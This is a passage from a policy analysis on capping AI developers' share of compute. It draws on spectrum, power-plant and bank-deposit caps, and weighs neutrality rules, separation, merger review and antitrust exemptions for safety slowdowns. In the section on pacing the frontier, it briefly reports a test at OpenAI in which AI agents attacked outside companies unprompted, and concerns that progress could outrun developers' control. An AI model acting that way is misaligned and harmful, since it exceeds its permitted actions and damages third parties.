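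Few operators were at the spectrum cap by 2001; the FCC found only four cases in the fifty most populous metropolitan areas. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index of spectrum holdings in those areas ranged from 1,270 to 1,801, while four equal operators at the cap would have produced 2,500. Most cities therefore had more competitors than the cap required, which strengthened the case for repeal. But these figures leave out any deals that companies didn't attempt because of the cap.

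Critics argued that the cap made networks less efficient. An operator that can't buy more spectrum has to build more masts to carry extra traffic, even if spectrum would be cheaper. *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* (Nobel, 2001) reported that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream were at or near the limit in several markets. The FCC believed that an operator could reach an efficient size with less than 45 MHz, but it expected growing demand to make the cap costly in crowded cities. Similarly, a capped AI developer could improve its software to get more from each chip, but this would be wasteful whenever another chip would have cost less.

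The FCC also looked for evidence of hoarding and found none. It pointed out that a company buying spectrum to keep out newcomers would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with every existing operator. Likewise, if Anthropic leased chips only to keep them from start-ups, OpenAI would benefit without paying.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, supported repeal. NTIA said fixed limits had arguably helped while competition was developing, but called them an arbitrary constraint once competition was vigorous. Congress had already required the FCC to review its telecommunications rules every two years and drop any that competition had made unnecessary. A compute cap could have a similar review, but at 2025's growth rate the world's stock of AI compute would grow ninefold in the two years between reviews.

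### What replaced the cap

The FCC now reviews spectrum deals case by case and looks more closely at any that would leave one company with about a third or more of the suitable spectrum in an area. The threshold in megahertz has risen as the FCC has made more spectrum available. CommLawBlog (2014) gave it as 194 MHz in most markets, and by 2026 it was 385 of 1,123 MHz.

The industry became much more concentrated after the cap ended. The number of national operators fell from six in 2003 to four a decade later (Federal Register, 2014). The share of subscribers with Verizon or AT&T rose from 51 per cent in 2004 to 68 per cent at the end of 2013. T-Mobile's takeover of Sprint in 2020 left three large national networks. Operators had other reasons to merge, such as nationwide coverage, but the old cap would probably have blocked some of these deals or forced the companies to sell spectrum.

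American mobile prices have continued to fall in recent years despite consolidation, though they might have fallen faster with more operators. *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications* (Genakos, Valletti and Verboven, 2018) compared 33 countries between 2002 and 2014. It estimated that a merger that reduces four operators to three raises customers' bills by about 16 per cent and investment per operator by about 19 per cent, but it found no clear effect on the industry's total investment. The paper studied mergers rather than caps, but it suggests that a cap that keeps a fourth operator in business could lower prices without reducing total investment.

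In *Policies Regarding Mobile Spectrum Holdings* (2012), the FCC asked for views on bringing back fixed limits on companies' spectrum holdings. Two years later it kept the case-by-case system but reserved up to 30 MHz in a coming auction for companies with little low-frequency spectrum. Low-frequency signals travel further and pass through walls better, and Verizon and AT&T held most of this spectrum. Eligibility depended on a company's holdings in each market, so even a large company could qualify.

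EchoStar's attempt to build a fourth national network shows how hard it can be for a company to become a competitor even when it has an input such as spectrum. Its subsidiary Dish bought licences for low-frequency spectrum in that auction, then agreed to become the fourth operator when T-Mobile took over Sprint. But EchoStar's mobile subscribers fell from 9.4 million in 2020 to about 7 million at the end of 2024, and only 1.3 million of them used its own network. Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026) reports that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened to revoke EchoStar's licences after SpaceX complained that Dish barely used them.

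In May 2026, the FCC approved EchoStar's sale of spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX. Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) puts AT&T's share at about 50 MHz for $23 billion. AT&T already had permission to use some of this spectrum, and the FCC says that within weeks it was in service at 23,000 sites and had raised 5G download speeds by up to 80 per cent. This is strong evidence that keeping an input from a large company can leave the input idle. However, AT&T achieved these gains before it owned the spectrum, so a lease might have been enough.

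The sale also shows how little the current system restricts large operators. The FCC calculated that AT&T would hold about a third or more of the low-frequency spectrum in 354 areas, home to around 65 per cent of Americans. It approved the purchase in all of them because Verizon and T-Mobile also had plenty of spectrum there. In December 2025, it had waived a separate 40 MHz limit on one band for another AT&T purchase. An oversight threshold for compute could similarly lead to closer reviews that seldom stop a company from growing.

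### Ofcom's auction caps

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, still uses fixed caps, but sets them for particular auctions. Before the 2018 auction, it barred any operator from ending up with more than 37 per cent of the spectrum that Ofcom expected to be usable by 2020. ITPro's *Ofcom caps EE and BT's spectrum bidding* reports that this limited BT, which owns EE, to buying at most 85 MHz in one of the two bands on sale. A second cap, on immediately usable spectrum, kept BT out of the other band, and O2 won all of it.

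The smaller operators had wanted more protection, and Three wanted a cap of 30 per cent. IBTimes UK's *Regulator sets cap to tackle EE and Vodafone spectrum strength* puts Three's share of spectrum at 15 per cent and O2's at 14. An analyst quoted in Land Mobile's *Ofcom to impose mobile spectrum caps in upcoming auction* warned that legal challenges would delay the sale and hurt consumers. Three and BT both went to court, and bidding did not begin until the following spring, after they had lost.

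Ofcom again set the cap at 37 per cent for its next large auction, in 2021. Ofcom's *Award of the 700 MHz and 3.6-3.8 GHz* gives this as 416 MHz. The table compares the most each operator could buy, according to Ofcom, with what it bought, as reported by Converge Digest.

| Operator | Most it could buy | Bought |
|---|---|---|
| EE | 120 MHz | 80 MHz |
| O2 | Not restricted | 60 MHz |
| Vodafone | 190 MHz | 40 MHz |
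| Three | 185 MHz | 20 MHz |

No operator reached its limit. EE might have bid for more without the cap, but the results give little sign that the cap blocked efficient use. The cap may have been useful mainly as insurance against one company taking most of the spectrum.

A 37 per cent cap also requires only three operators. Vodafone and Three merged in 2025, and the combined company and its two rivals were the only bidders in that October's auction. Each of the three bought the same amount of spectrum for £13 million (Mann 2025, *Ofcom spectrum auction*). A government that wanted four AI developers would need a cap below a third and some way to keep the fourth in business.

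### The Texas limit on power plants

Texas is a closer comparison in one respect, because private companies build both power plants and data centres. When the state opened its electricity market to competition, it needed to keep the former monopolies from dominating. The Texas Utilities Code's *Limitation of Ownership of Installed Capacity* bars any generating company from owning and controlling more than 20 per cent of the capacity located in a region or able to deliver power to it. Affiliated companies' capacity counts towards the limit.

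The phrase "own and control" leaves out plants that a company may control through a contract without owning them. A compute cap with this wording would count almost none of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A bill in the Texas Legislature would have counted capacity that a company either owned or controlled, but the 2026 statute still says "own and control". The law also let some companies leave certain older plants out of their totals if they met pollution rules. Only companies whose affiliated utility had more than 27 per cent of the region's capacity in 1999 qualified, so the exemption helped the companies furthest above the limit.

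Enforcing a cap depends on regular reports. The Public Utility Commission of Texas collects capacity figures from generating companies, city utilities and cooperatives, and requires any company with more than 20 per cent of capacity to file a plan for reducing its market power. Under *Tex. Utils. Code Section 39.153*, a utility can also comply by auctioning the rights to some of its plants' output. The utility keeps the plants, but its affiliates may not buy the rights. An AI company above a compute cap could rent out its excess chips on similar terms.

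The limit has lasted because it is well above most companies' shares and because it rises as the market grows. Texas has built a great deal of wind and solar power since the limit took effect, so it hasn't prevented heavy private investment. Bills in 2021 and 2023 would have raised the limit to 25 per cent, but neither changed the law.

Yet a company can have market power with less than 20 per cent of capacity. Suppose a region has 100 gigawatts of power plants and the largest company owns 18. On a hot afternoon when demand reaches 90 gigawatts, the other companies can supply only 82, so the largest can charge almost any price the rules allow for the remaining 8. In 2007 staff at the Texas regulator accused TXU, then the state's largest generator, of pushing up wholesale prices two summers earlier. The company denied wrongdoing and settled for $15 million. A compute cap would also be weakest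 during shortages. If chips were severely scarce, customers might have to accept a developer's terms even if it held much less than 25 per cent of all compute.

### The American limit on bank deposits

The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 made it much easier for American banks to merge across state lines. Congress feared that a few banks would become too large, so it also capped their share of the country's deposits. Regulators may not approve an interstate merger if the resulting bank and its affiliates would control more than 10 per cent (ILSR, *Market Share Cap*). Brookings (2016) criticised this figure as arbitrary and found no basis for it in antitrust law or economics.

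A bank may still pass 10 per cent by attracting new customers. JPMorgan did so. *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* describes how it then grew further by buying First Republic in 2023 under an exemption for failing banks. A separate limit on mergers between financial companies, based on their liabilities, has a similar exemption. If a compute cap had a similar exemption, a hyperscaler could buy a bankrupt developer in a crash, when concentration might already be rising.

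The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns against corporate concentration, reports in *Market Share Caps* that the five largest banks' share of deposits rose from 12 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in the fifteen years after the act. A limit of 10 per cent per bank could not prevent this, since it allows five banks to reach half the total by merger alone. It would do even less to restrain OpenAI and Anthropic, which have gained most of their compute by leasing new capacity rather than buying competitors.

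Banks have also tried to change how regulators calculate the total. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Bank of America had $584 billion in domestic deposits, and the 10 per cent limit was about $648 billion. According to American Banker's *B of A Said to Lack Allies for a Higher Deposit Cap*, the bank wanted the total to include credit union deposits and suggested adding money market funds. Together, the changes would have raised the limit to $942 billion while leaving the 10 per cent figure the same, so the bank could have acquired $358 billion in deposits instead of about $64 billion. A company near a compute cap would have a similar reason to argue for including old chips, consumer graphics cards or Chinese data centres in the world total.

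### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export control meant to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries. It therefore did not limit any company's share of the world's compute, but it required some companies to calculate what share of their own compute was in each country.

An American cloud company could apply for a general approval to send chips abroad without a licence for each order. In return, it had to keep at least half its AI compute in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and 18 allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put at most 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates.

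The rule measured compute by a chip's rated speed, adjusted for the precision of its calculations, so companies could combine different kinds of chip in one total. A compute cap could use the same records and a similar unit, but it would also need figures for the world total. The limits applied mainly to cloud companies, so chips that Microsoft rented to OpenAI would have appeared in Microsoft's total. The reports would therefore not have been enough for a cap on operators.

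In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, so nobody learned how accurate such reports would be. The department argued that the rule would hold back American innovation, burden companies and damage relations with other countries.

### How compute differs

| Input | Who creates new supply | How long it lasts | How a regulator learns the total |
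|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | The state, by making frequencies available | Indefinitely | From its own licences |
| Power plants | Mostly private companies | Decades | From owners' reports |
| Bank deposits | Banks and their customers | Until customers withdraw them | From banks' reports |
| Compute | Private companies, using chips from a few suppliers | A few years | From estimates, unless the law requires reports |

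A spectrum cap can't reduce the amount of spectrum. If the FCC stops AT&T from buying a licence, another company can use the frequencies, although EchoStar's experience shows that the other company may use them badly. If a compute cap stops Anthropic from leasing a planned data centre, the owner may be unable to borrow the money to build it. A compute cap could therefore do more harm than the spectrum caps did. Texas shows that private companies can keep building under a cap, but electricity is equally useful whichever power company produces it. A smaller AI developer with the same chips may have a worse model and so be unable to pay the same rent.

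A limit on new purchases reduces a company's share of compute much faster than its share of spectrum, because chips soon become obsolete. An operator that stops buying spectrum can keep its share for decades, so regulators may have to force a sale to reduce it. Mistakes would also be easier to correct with compute, because any chips that went to the wrong company under a cap would soon lose their value.

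The FCC must also approve transfers of spectrum licences, so it can check each deal against a limit before the deal takes effect. In the year to August 2001, it dealt with transfers of about 1,305 licences covered by the cap, most of them within ninety days. No agency approves leases of AI chips within the United States, so Congress would have to create a similar approval power for a compute cap.

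The timing of the FCC's cap is the hardest part to copy. The cap took effect before most of the new spectrum went on sale, so it could keep the original operators from buying too much without taking anything from them. A compute cap would have to either take away capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have already leased or exempt those leases. An exemption would protect the two companies the government most wanted to restrain, much as the Texas exemption helped the largest generators.

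## Weighing a cap against other remedies

A compute cap would be harder to set up than the spectrum cap was, so a government should be clear about what it wants the cap to achieve and check whether a simpler rule would work just as well.

### What a cap could achieve

The most direct benefit of a cap would be cheaper compute for companies below it. A company at its cap couldn't rent more, so the rent would depend on what the next operator could afford. A company that hosts open-weight models and needs 500 megawatts would pay $7.5 billion less a year at $15 million per megawatt than at $30 million, which is within the range Patel expects the leaders to bid.

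Cheaper compute could also keep more independent developers in business. A customer that lost access to one developer's models, as Windsurf did, would have more alternatives. But if Google and Meta used the freed chips to rank advertisements, a law firm would have the same choice of models as before.

A cap would also limit one company's power over everyone else. A developer with half the world's compute could decide which research went ahead and which countries' firms got good service, even if its prices were reasonable. Competition law mostly deals with prices, quality and the exclusion of rivals, so it does little to limit this kind of power. A cap would apply however well the company behaved. But it would not limit the company's money or lobbying, and the agency enforcing it would gain a say over every large order of chips.

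A cap brings these benefits only if it binds. Under the companies' published plans, OpenAI would have at most about 19 per cent of the world's computing output at the end of 2028, and Anthropic about half as much. A 5 per cent cap would bind immediately, but a 25 per cent cap would therefore be insurance against Patel's forecast, and would impose little burden beyond reporting until the forecast started to come true.

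### Objections that depend on the level

Critics can fairly object that a cap wastes economies of scale. The entry model gives a rough estimate of the cost of duplicated research. Suppose customers spend $400 billion a year and each developer spends $25 billion on research.

| Yearly total | Two developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer spending | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $200 billion | $300 billion |
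| Research | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Developers' combined profit | $150 billion | $0 |

Because the model holds total spending constant, customers gain 400 × ln(1.5), or about $162 billion a year, from the one-third lower price with four developers. The developers lose $150 billion in profit. The overall gain is only about $12 billion, so nearly all of the benefit to customers comes at the developers' expense.

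That gain may also not come from the cap. In the model, the third and fourth developers enter without help, so a cap is useful only if something would otherwise keep them out, such as the leaders outbidding them for chips. A much tighter cap could do real damage. If it led 20 operators to each develop a leading model, research alone would cost $500 billion, more than customers spend. The limit on the size of a single training run is a smaller worry, since even a 5 per cent cap would allow each company about 10,000 megawatts in 2028, more than fifty times what the main run for Mythos used.

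A tighter cap also moves more compute to operators with less use for it. If a gigawatt went from Anthropic, which earns about $27 million a year per megawatt, to a host earning $18 million, annual revenue would fall by $9 billion. Part of Anthropic's higher revenue may come from market power, so the loss to society would probably be smaller. It would be worse if nobody rented the chips, leaving them like the spectrum EchoStar barely used. A statute could reduce this risk by letting a capped company rent any capacity that its owner had offered openly for, say, 90 days without finding a tenant.

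The effect on competition with China also depends on the cap's level. A 25 per cent cap would allow an American company 50 gigawatts at the end of 2028, at least five times what Patel expects China to add that year with its own chips. A 5 per cent cap looks riskier. If the Chinese government put all the domestic chips that Patel expects for 2028 and 2029 into one project, it would have the equivalent of about 22–24 American gigawatts. An American company could have only 14 if the world total had reached 280 by then. Whatever the level, the United States would also need to stop Chinese buyers from getting the chips that capped companies gave up.

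### Objections to any cap that binds

Any binding cap removes the highest bidders from part of the market, which makes new data centres less profitable. New Carlisle cost roughly $39 million per megawatt. Before paying for electricity and staff, an owner would recover that in 1.3 years at an annual rent of $30 million per megawatt, or in 2.6 years at $15 million. Both are well within a five-year lease, so most projects would still make sense with a reliable tenant. But lenders may trust a five-year commitment from Anthropic more than one from a start-up.

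For the next year or two, chip supply depends more on lithography machines than on rents, and higher rents mostly move money from developers to chip owners. Over a longer period, high rents give ASML and its suppliers a reason to expand. A cap would weaken that incentive just when extra supply would help small developers most.

A cap also limits how much a company can sell of a product that customers prefer. If a developer at its limit released a much better model, it could not add chips to meet demand, so it would probably raise the price. It could instead license the model to independent hosts, which would run it on chips the developer did not control. A drafter who wanted to encourage this would have to exclude those chips from the developer's share and check that the hosts were independent.

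The hardest objection to a cap is that having more developers makes a safety slowdown harder to coordinate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers who would like to slow down but fear that their rivals would not. If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise to pause, the chance that all of them keep it is 81 per cent with two developers, 66 per cent with four and 12 per cent with twenty.

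Supporters of a cap can reply that the leading companies would have fewer chips for research, so the frontier might move more slowly. They can also argue that a pause required by law does not rely on promises, and that inspectors could manage four companies about as well as two. But if a cap does bring more companies to the frontier, a government will still have more companies to supervise there.

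### Neutrality rules

A neutrality rule regulates how a developer treats its customers rather than how large it is. Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a statute that would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers, including the developer's own applications and any company it has invested in. The ban covers price, speed, reliability and which versions of a model a customer can use. A developer could still charge more for faster service if it offered the same terms to everyone in the same position.

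The draft would also ban a developer from giving affiliated customers priority when compute is short, charging a customer for switching to another model, or using private information from a customer's application to compete with it. The developer would have to publish its prices and its reasons for refusing service. It could still turn away sanctioned companies or stop fraud and security breaches.

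Under this rule, Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf merely because OpenAI might buy it. Ramzanali and Rajan also describe a January 2026 case in which Anthropic stopped xAI from using Claude through Cursor. Cursor was Anthropic's customer and xAI was Cursor's, so the restriction affected a company that had no contract with Anthropic for that service.

Equal access prices would not stop a price squeeze, because a developer's own application can lose money on paper while the developer collects the access fee. To prevent this, a regulator would have to check that the application's price covered the fee and its other costs, which would require detailed accounts for every product.

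Neutrality also depends on deciding which customers are similarly situated. During a shortage, a developer might reasonably favour a hospital over a video game, or a customer with a three-year contract over one that could leave next week. Anthropic said it dropped Windsurf to save capacity for lasting partnerships. Under a neutrality rule, a court would have had to decide whether to believe that explanation.

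No American law imposed such a rule on model developers in late 2026. The FTC could try to write one under its existing powers, but Ramzanali and Rajan expect that to lead to litigation, and they prefer an act of Congress. The closest bill is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced in June. It would stop the largest platforms from unfairly favouring their own products or using business users' private data to copy their products. But it covers only platforms with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*. OpenAI and Anthropic are far below that threshold, so the bill might restrict how Google treats rival applications without restricting the two leading developers.

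Business groups oppose the bill anyway. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter in Opposition to AICOA S.4746* (2026) objects that it requires no proof of market power or harm to competition, and warns of higher costs for start-ups and slower progress in AI. Geoffrey Manne, president of the law and economics research centre ICLE, criticises the bill for restricting common practices such as product integration and default settings (ICLE, 2026). The complaint about market power applies even more to the Vanderbilt draft, which has no size threshold. As written, the draft would cover a ten-person company that sold access to one small model, though a revenue threshold would easily fix this.

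Other critics doubt that the market needs a new rule. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* (2025) argues that competition among chips, clouds and models is healthy and that existing antitrust law can handle any problems. Chilson (2025), in testimony to a House antitrust subcommittee, said that governments should remove old regulatory barriers and avoid creating new ones. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that rapid turnover can produce a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has market power for a few months. That is long enough to ruin an application company that depends on the newest model, even though the market looks competitive over five years.

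### Separating clouds, models and applications

Separation would remove the reason to discriminate, so nobody would have to police individual decisions. One version would stop a company from owning both a large cloud business and a model developer, so Google would have to give up either Google Cloud or Gemini. Another would stop a model developer from selling applications, so OpenAI would have to sell off ChatGPT.

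American courts can order a breakup if a company has broken antitrust law, but they seldom do. A federal judge found in 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising technology. In September 2026 the court rejected a breakup of that business (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Breaking up AI companies that no court has found to have broken the law would almost certainly take a new statute.

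Separating clouds from models would also target the wrong companies if the concern is a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither has a large cloud business to sell. Google is their strongest competitor, and an independent Gemini company would lose its parent's profits and have to compete with them to rent compute. Separating models from applications would restrain the two leaders, but it isn't clear where the model ends and the application begins. A coding tool that plans a task, runs tests and corrects mistakes relies on training that the developer designed for that tool. Separating the model from the tool could make both worse.

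### Reviewing mergers and partnerships

Merger review can stop a large company from buying a competitor. Under the Clayton Act, American agencies can already challenge an acquisition that may substantially lessen competition, and companies must report large deals in advance. But AI companies often gain influence without a conventional takeover.

In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exclusive business. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to leave its partner and could give the partner sensitive information about the developer's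 technology. Ramzanali and Rajan highlight the finding that one hyperscaler gave a start-up lower priority for leading chips so that it could serve its partner, a large developer.

The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and regulators have struggled to apply merger rules to partnerships. The British competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a merger it could review. Companies can also hire a firm's leaders without buying the firm. When OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf collapsed, Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other key staff and to license its technology. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought the rest of Windsurf.

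Agencies could do more with their existing powers by treating board rights, exclusive supply and large investments as parts of one deal. They could also require a cloud company to keep selling chips to its partner's rivals on equal terms. But merger review can't stop a company from growing by signing ordinary leases for new data centres, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

### Portability

Portability rules make it easier to leave a cloud provider by limiting the fees for moving data out and requiring services to work with common formats. A developer can then threaten to leave when its contract comes up for renewal. The European Union has gone furthest with its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. The act gives customers a right to switch cloud providers and, as adopted, bans switching charges from January 2027. The United States has no comparable law. The Grassley–Klobuchar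 bill would stop covered platforms from blocking business users who want to move their own data.

These rules help an accounting firm with ten years of files in one cloud more than they help a frontier developer. Anthropic already uses several clouds, and hundreds of billions of dollars in purchase commitments tie it to them. Moving from Google's chips to Nvidia's also means rewriting and testing software, and a ban on fees would not remove that expense. During a shortage, a right to leave helps little if no other provider has chips available.

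### Public compute and open-weight models

A government can also fund alternatives to the leading companies instead of restricting them. It can buy or rent chips and lend them to universities and small companies, or pay for open-weight models that anyone can run. Both are legal now, and some governments are doing them. The European Union supports shared computing centres called AI Factories, and the US National AI Research Resource has given researchers access to chips and models since 2024.

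Public compute is expensive at the scale a frontier developer needs. At New Carlisle's cost of about $48,000 per H100 equivalent, giving one developer as much compute as OpenAI used at the end of 2024 would cost about $18 billion. Doing so for four developers would cost $74 billion, and the hardware would be out of date within a few years. A smaller budget can support research, specialised models and the hosting of existing models, but not a new frontier developer.

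Neither open weights nor public compute works very well alone. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that open weights alone leave control with whoever owns the chips, while public compute alone gives it to whoever decides who may use the machines. He suggests tying the two together. For example, a government could lend a developer chips on condition that the developer publishes the resulting model, and reserve other public chips for running it.

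In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei made a similar point about open weights. He thinks they help but shift power towards whoever has the most chips, mainly the frontier developers and perhaps the hardware makers. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people doubt open ones, but the number of chips needed to run Kimi K3.1 Pro supports his point. Amodei also supports the Trump administration's reported plan to test open-weight models as they approach the frontier. If the tests are expensive, the plan could delay the models that put the most pressure on closed developers' prices.

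### The rules that leading developers want

While others were proposing limits on the size of the leading AI developers, the developers were asking for limits on the speed of AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Two months later *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for a slowdown in three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

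Amodei gave two reasons. AI systems were starting to do much of the work of building their successors, so progress might outrun the developers' ability to control it. And in a test at OpenAI, a large group of AI agents had attacked outside companies without being told to. He feared that a more capable group could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within a year. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI also pledged to slow down, and paused training of its most capable models.

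A developer that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival, so Amodei wants the companies to coordinate. American law makes that risky. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damage they caused. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes a suit, filed within days of Amodei's essay, claiming that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers.

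A bill already before Congress would reduce this risk. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information and assistance about serious security risks, including attempts by Chinese companies to copy American models. They could also agree to delay training or releasing models, if reducing such risks was essentially their only purpose and they first notified the Justice Department in writing. In a lawsuit, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that failed this test or was likely to make AI less safe.

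The safeguards on joint delays are weak. The companies must give notice but don't need approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay can last. It requires the government to keep the notices secret, so a start-up might never learn that its competitors had agreed to hold back a model it needed. The bill says explicitly that the exemption does not permit price-fixing or dividing up a market, but that statement applies only to sharing information. A delay with a commercial motive should still fail the purpose test, but an outsider would struggle to discover the motive.

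### How slowing down could protect the leaders

Each of the two leading companies spends much of its research budget on keeping up with the other. If Anthropic alone halved the $20 billion a year it spends on research computing, it would probably lose customers to OpenAI. If both companies halved their spending under a lawful agreement, each could save billions without losing much business to the other. They would save the same amount whether the agreement was a sincere safety measure or a cartel.

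The agreement may also hurt smaller rivals, depending on who has to slow down. If the limit applies only to the most capable models, developers three months behind catch up in three months. The leaders can then no longer charge high prices for new capabilities, though they keep their customers and their leases. If everyone must slow down, the developers who are behind stay behind for as long as the rule lasts.

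Amodei says that Anthropic deliberately supports the first kind of rule, and gives the example of SB 53, a California safety law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Such exemptions matter because testing and legal work cost about the same for a large company as for a small one. Compliance costs of $50 million would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue of about $68 billion, but 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million.

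Many officials and commentators distrust AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Law360's headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* sums up the administration's view. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down.

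However, a stable cartel would be hard to organise. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, thinks technology executives are too competitive to sustain one, and notes that Mark Zuckerberg does not want to take part. If the other companies paused while Meta kept training, they would give it a chance to catch up. This makes a purely commercial motive less plausible. It also explains why the companies would want the government to bind everyone, since that arrangement is the most likely to protect them.

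In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a new exemption, and many wanted the agencies to explain what existing law allows. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but its answer would not bind private plaintiffs, so the risk of a lawsuit like the one in September would remain. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of danger. Companies that obey such a law have not conspired with anyone, and legislators rather than competitors would decide who had to stop.

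That solution looks distant. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an effort to attach the exemption to military legislation instead. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which predicts investigations of AI companies, chips and data centres. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a neutrality law or a compute cap would still need some Republican support.

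### Matching the remedy to the problem

A government could start by requiring large operators to report their compute, their major leases and the terms on which they sell access, because most of the other remedies need that information. It could then use the table to choose a remedy based on the reports and customers' complaints.

| Problem | Evidence to look for | First remedy | If the problem persists |
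|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is scarce for everyone | Even the leaders pay high rents and run short | Faster construction and public compute | A reserved share of public compute for small developers |
| The leaders have locked up the supply | Rivals with money and customers can't get leases | Approval of very large leases | A cap on additions, then on total compute |
| Access is unfair | Similar customers get different prices, speed or chips | Neutrality and portability rules | Limits on exclusive partnerships |
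| Developers favour their own applications | Rival applications get models late or can't match the developer's price | Neutrality with a check on margins | Separation of the application |
| One company has too much political power | A government or essential industry can't function without it | An oversight threshold and a second supplier | A cap on total compute |

The first two problems are easy to confuse, because in both cases a small developer can't find chips. A regulator can tell them apart by looking at how the leaders use the chips they hold. If those chips are busy and the leaders are still paying extra for short-term capacity, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, the world probably needs more chips, and a cap would only change which companies don't have enough. If the leaders have reserved far more capacity than they can use, or have signed leases that stop owners from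 supplying anyone else, a cap makes more sense.

An unfair refusal needs a quicker response than a shortage does. Windsurf had less than a week's notice before it lost most of its access to Claude, and an antitrust case can take years. A neutrality law should therefore let a regulator restore service while it investigates. Separation should wait until the regulator has tried and failed to enforce neutrality, since a breakup is slow and almost impossible to reverse.

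Political power is the hardest problem to measure, and prices are a poor guide to it. An agency could instead estimate how long hospitals, banks or the armed forces would need to replace a company's service if the company withdrew it without warning. If they would need only a few weeks, buying from a second supplier is probably enough. If they would need more than a year and no other operator has the spare compute to take over, the government has a reason to cap the company's share, even if every customer is satisfied with the price.
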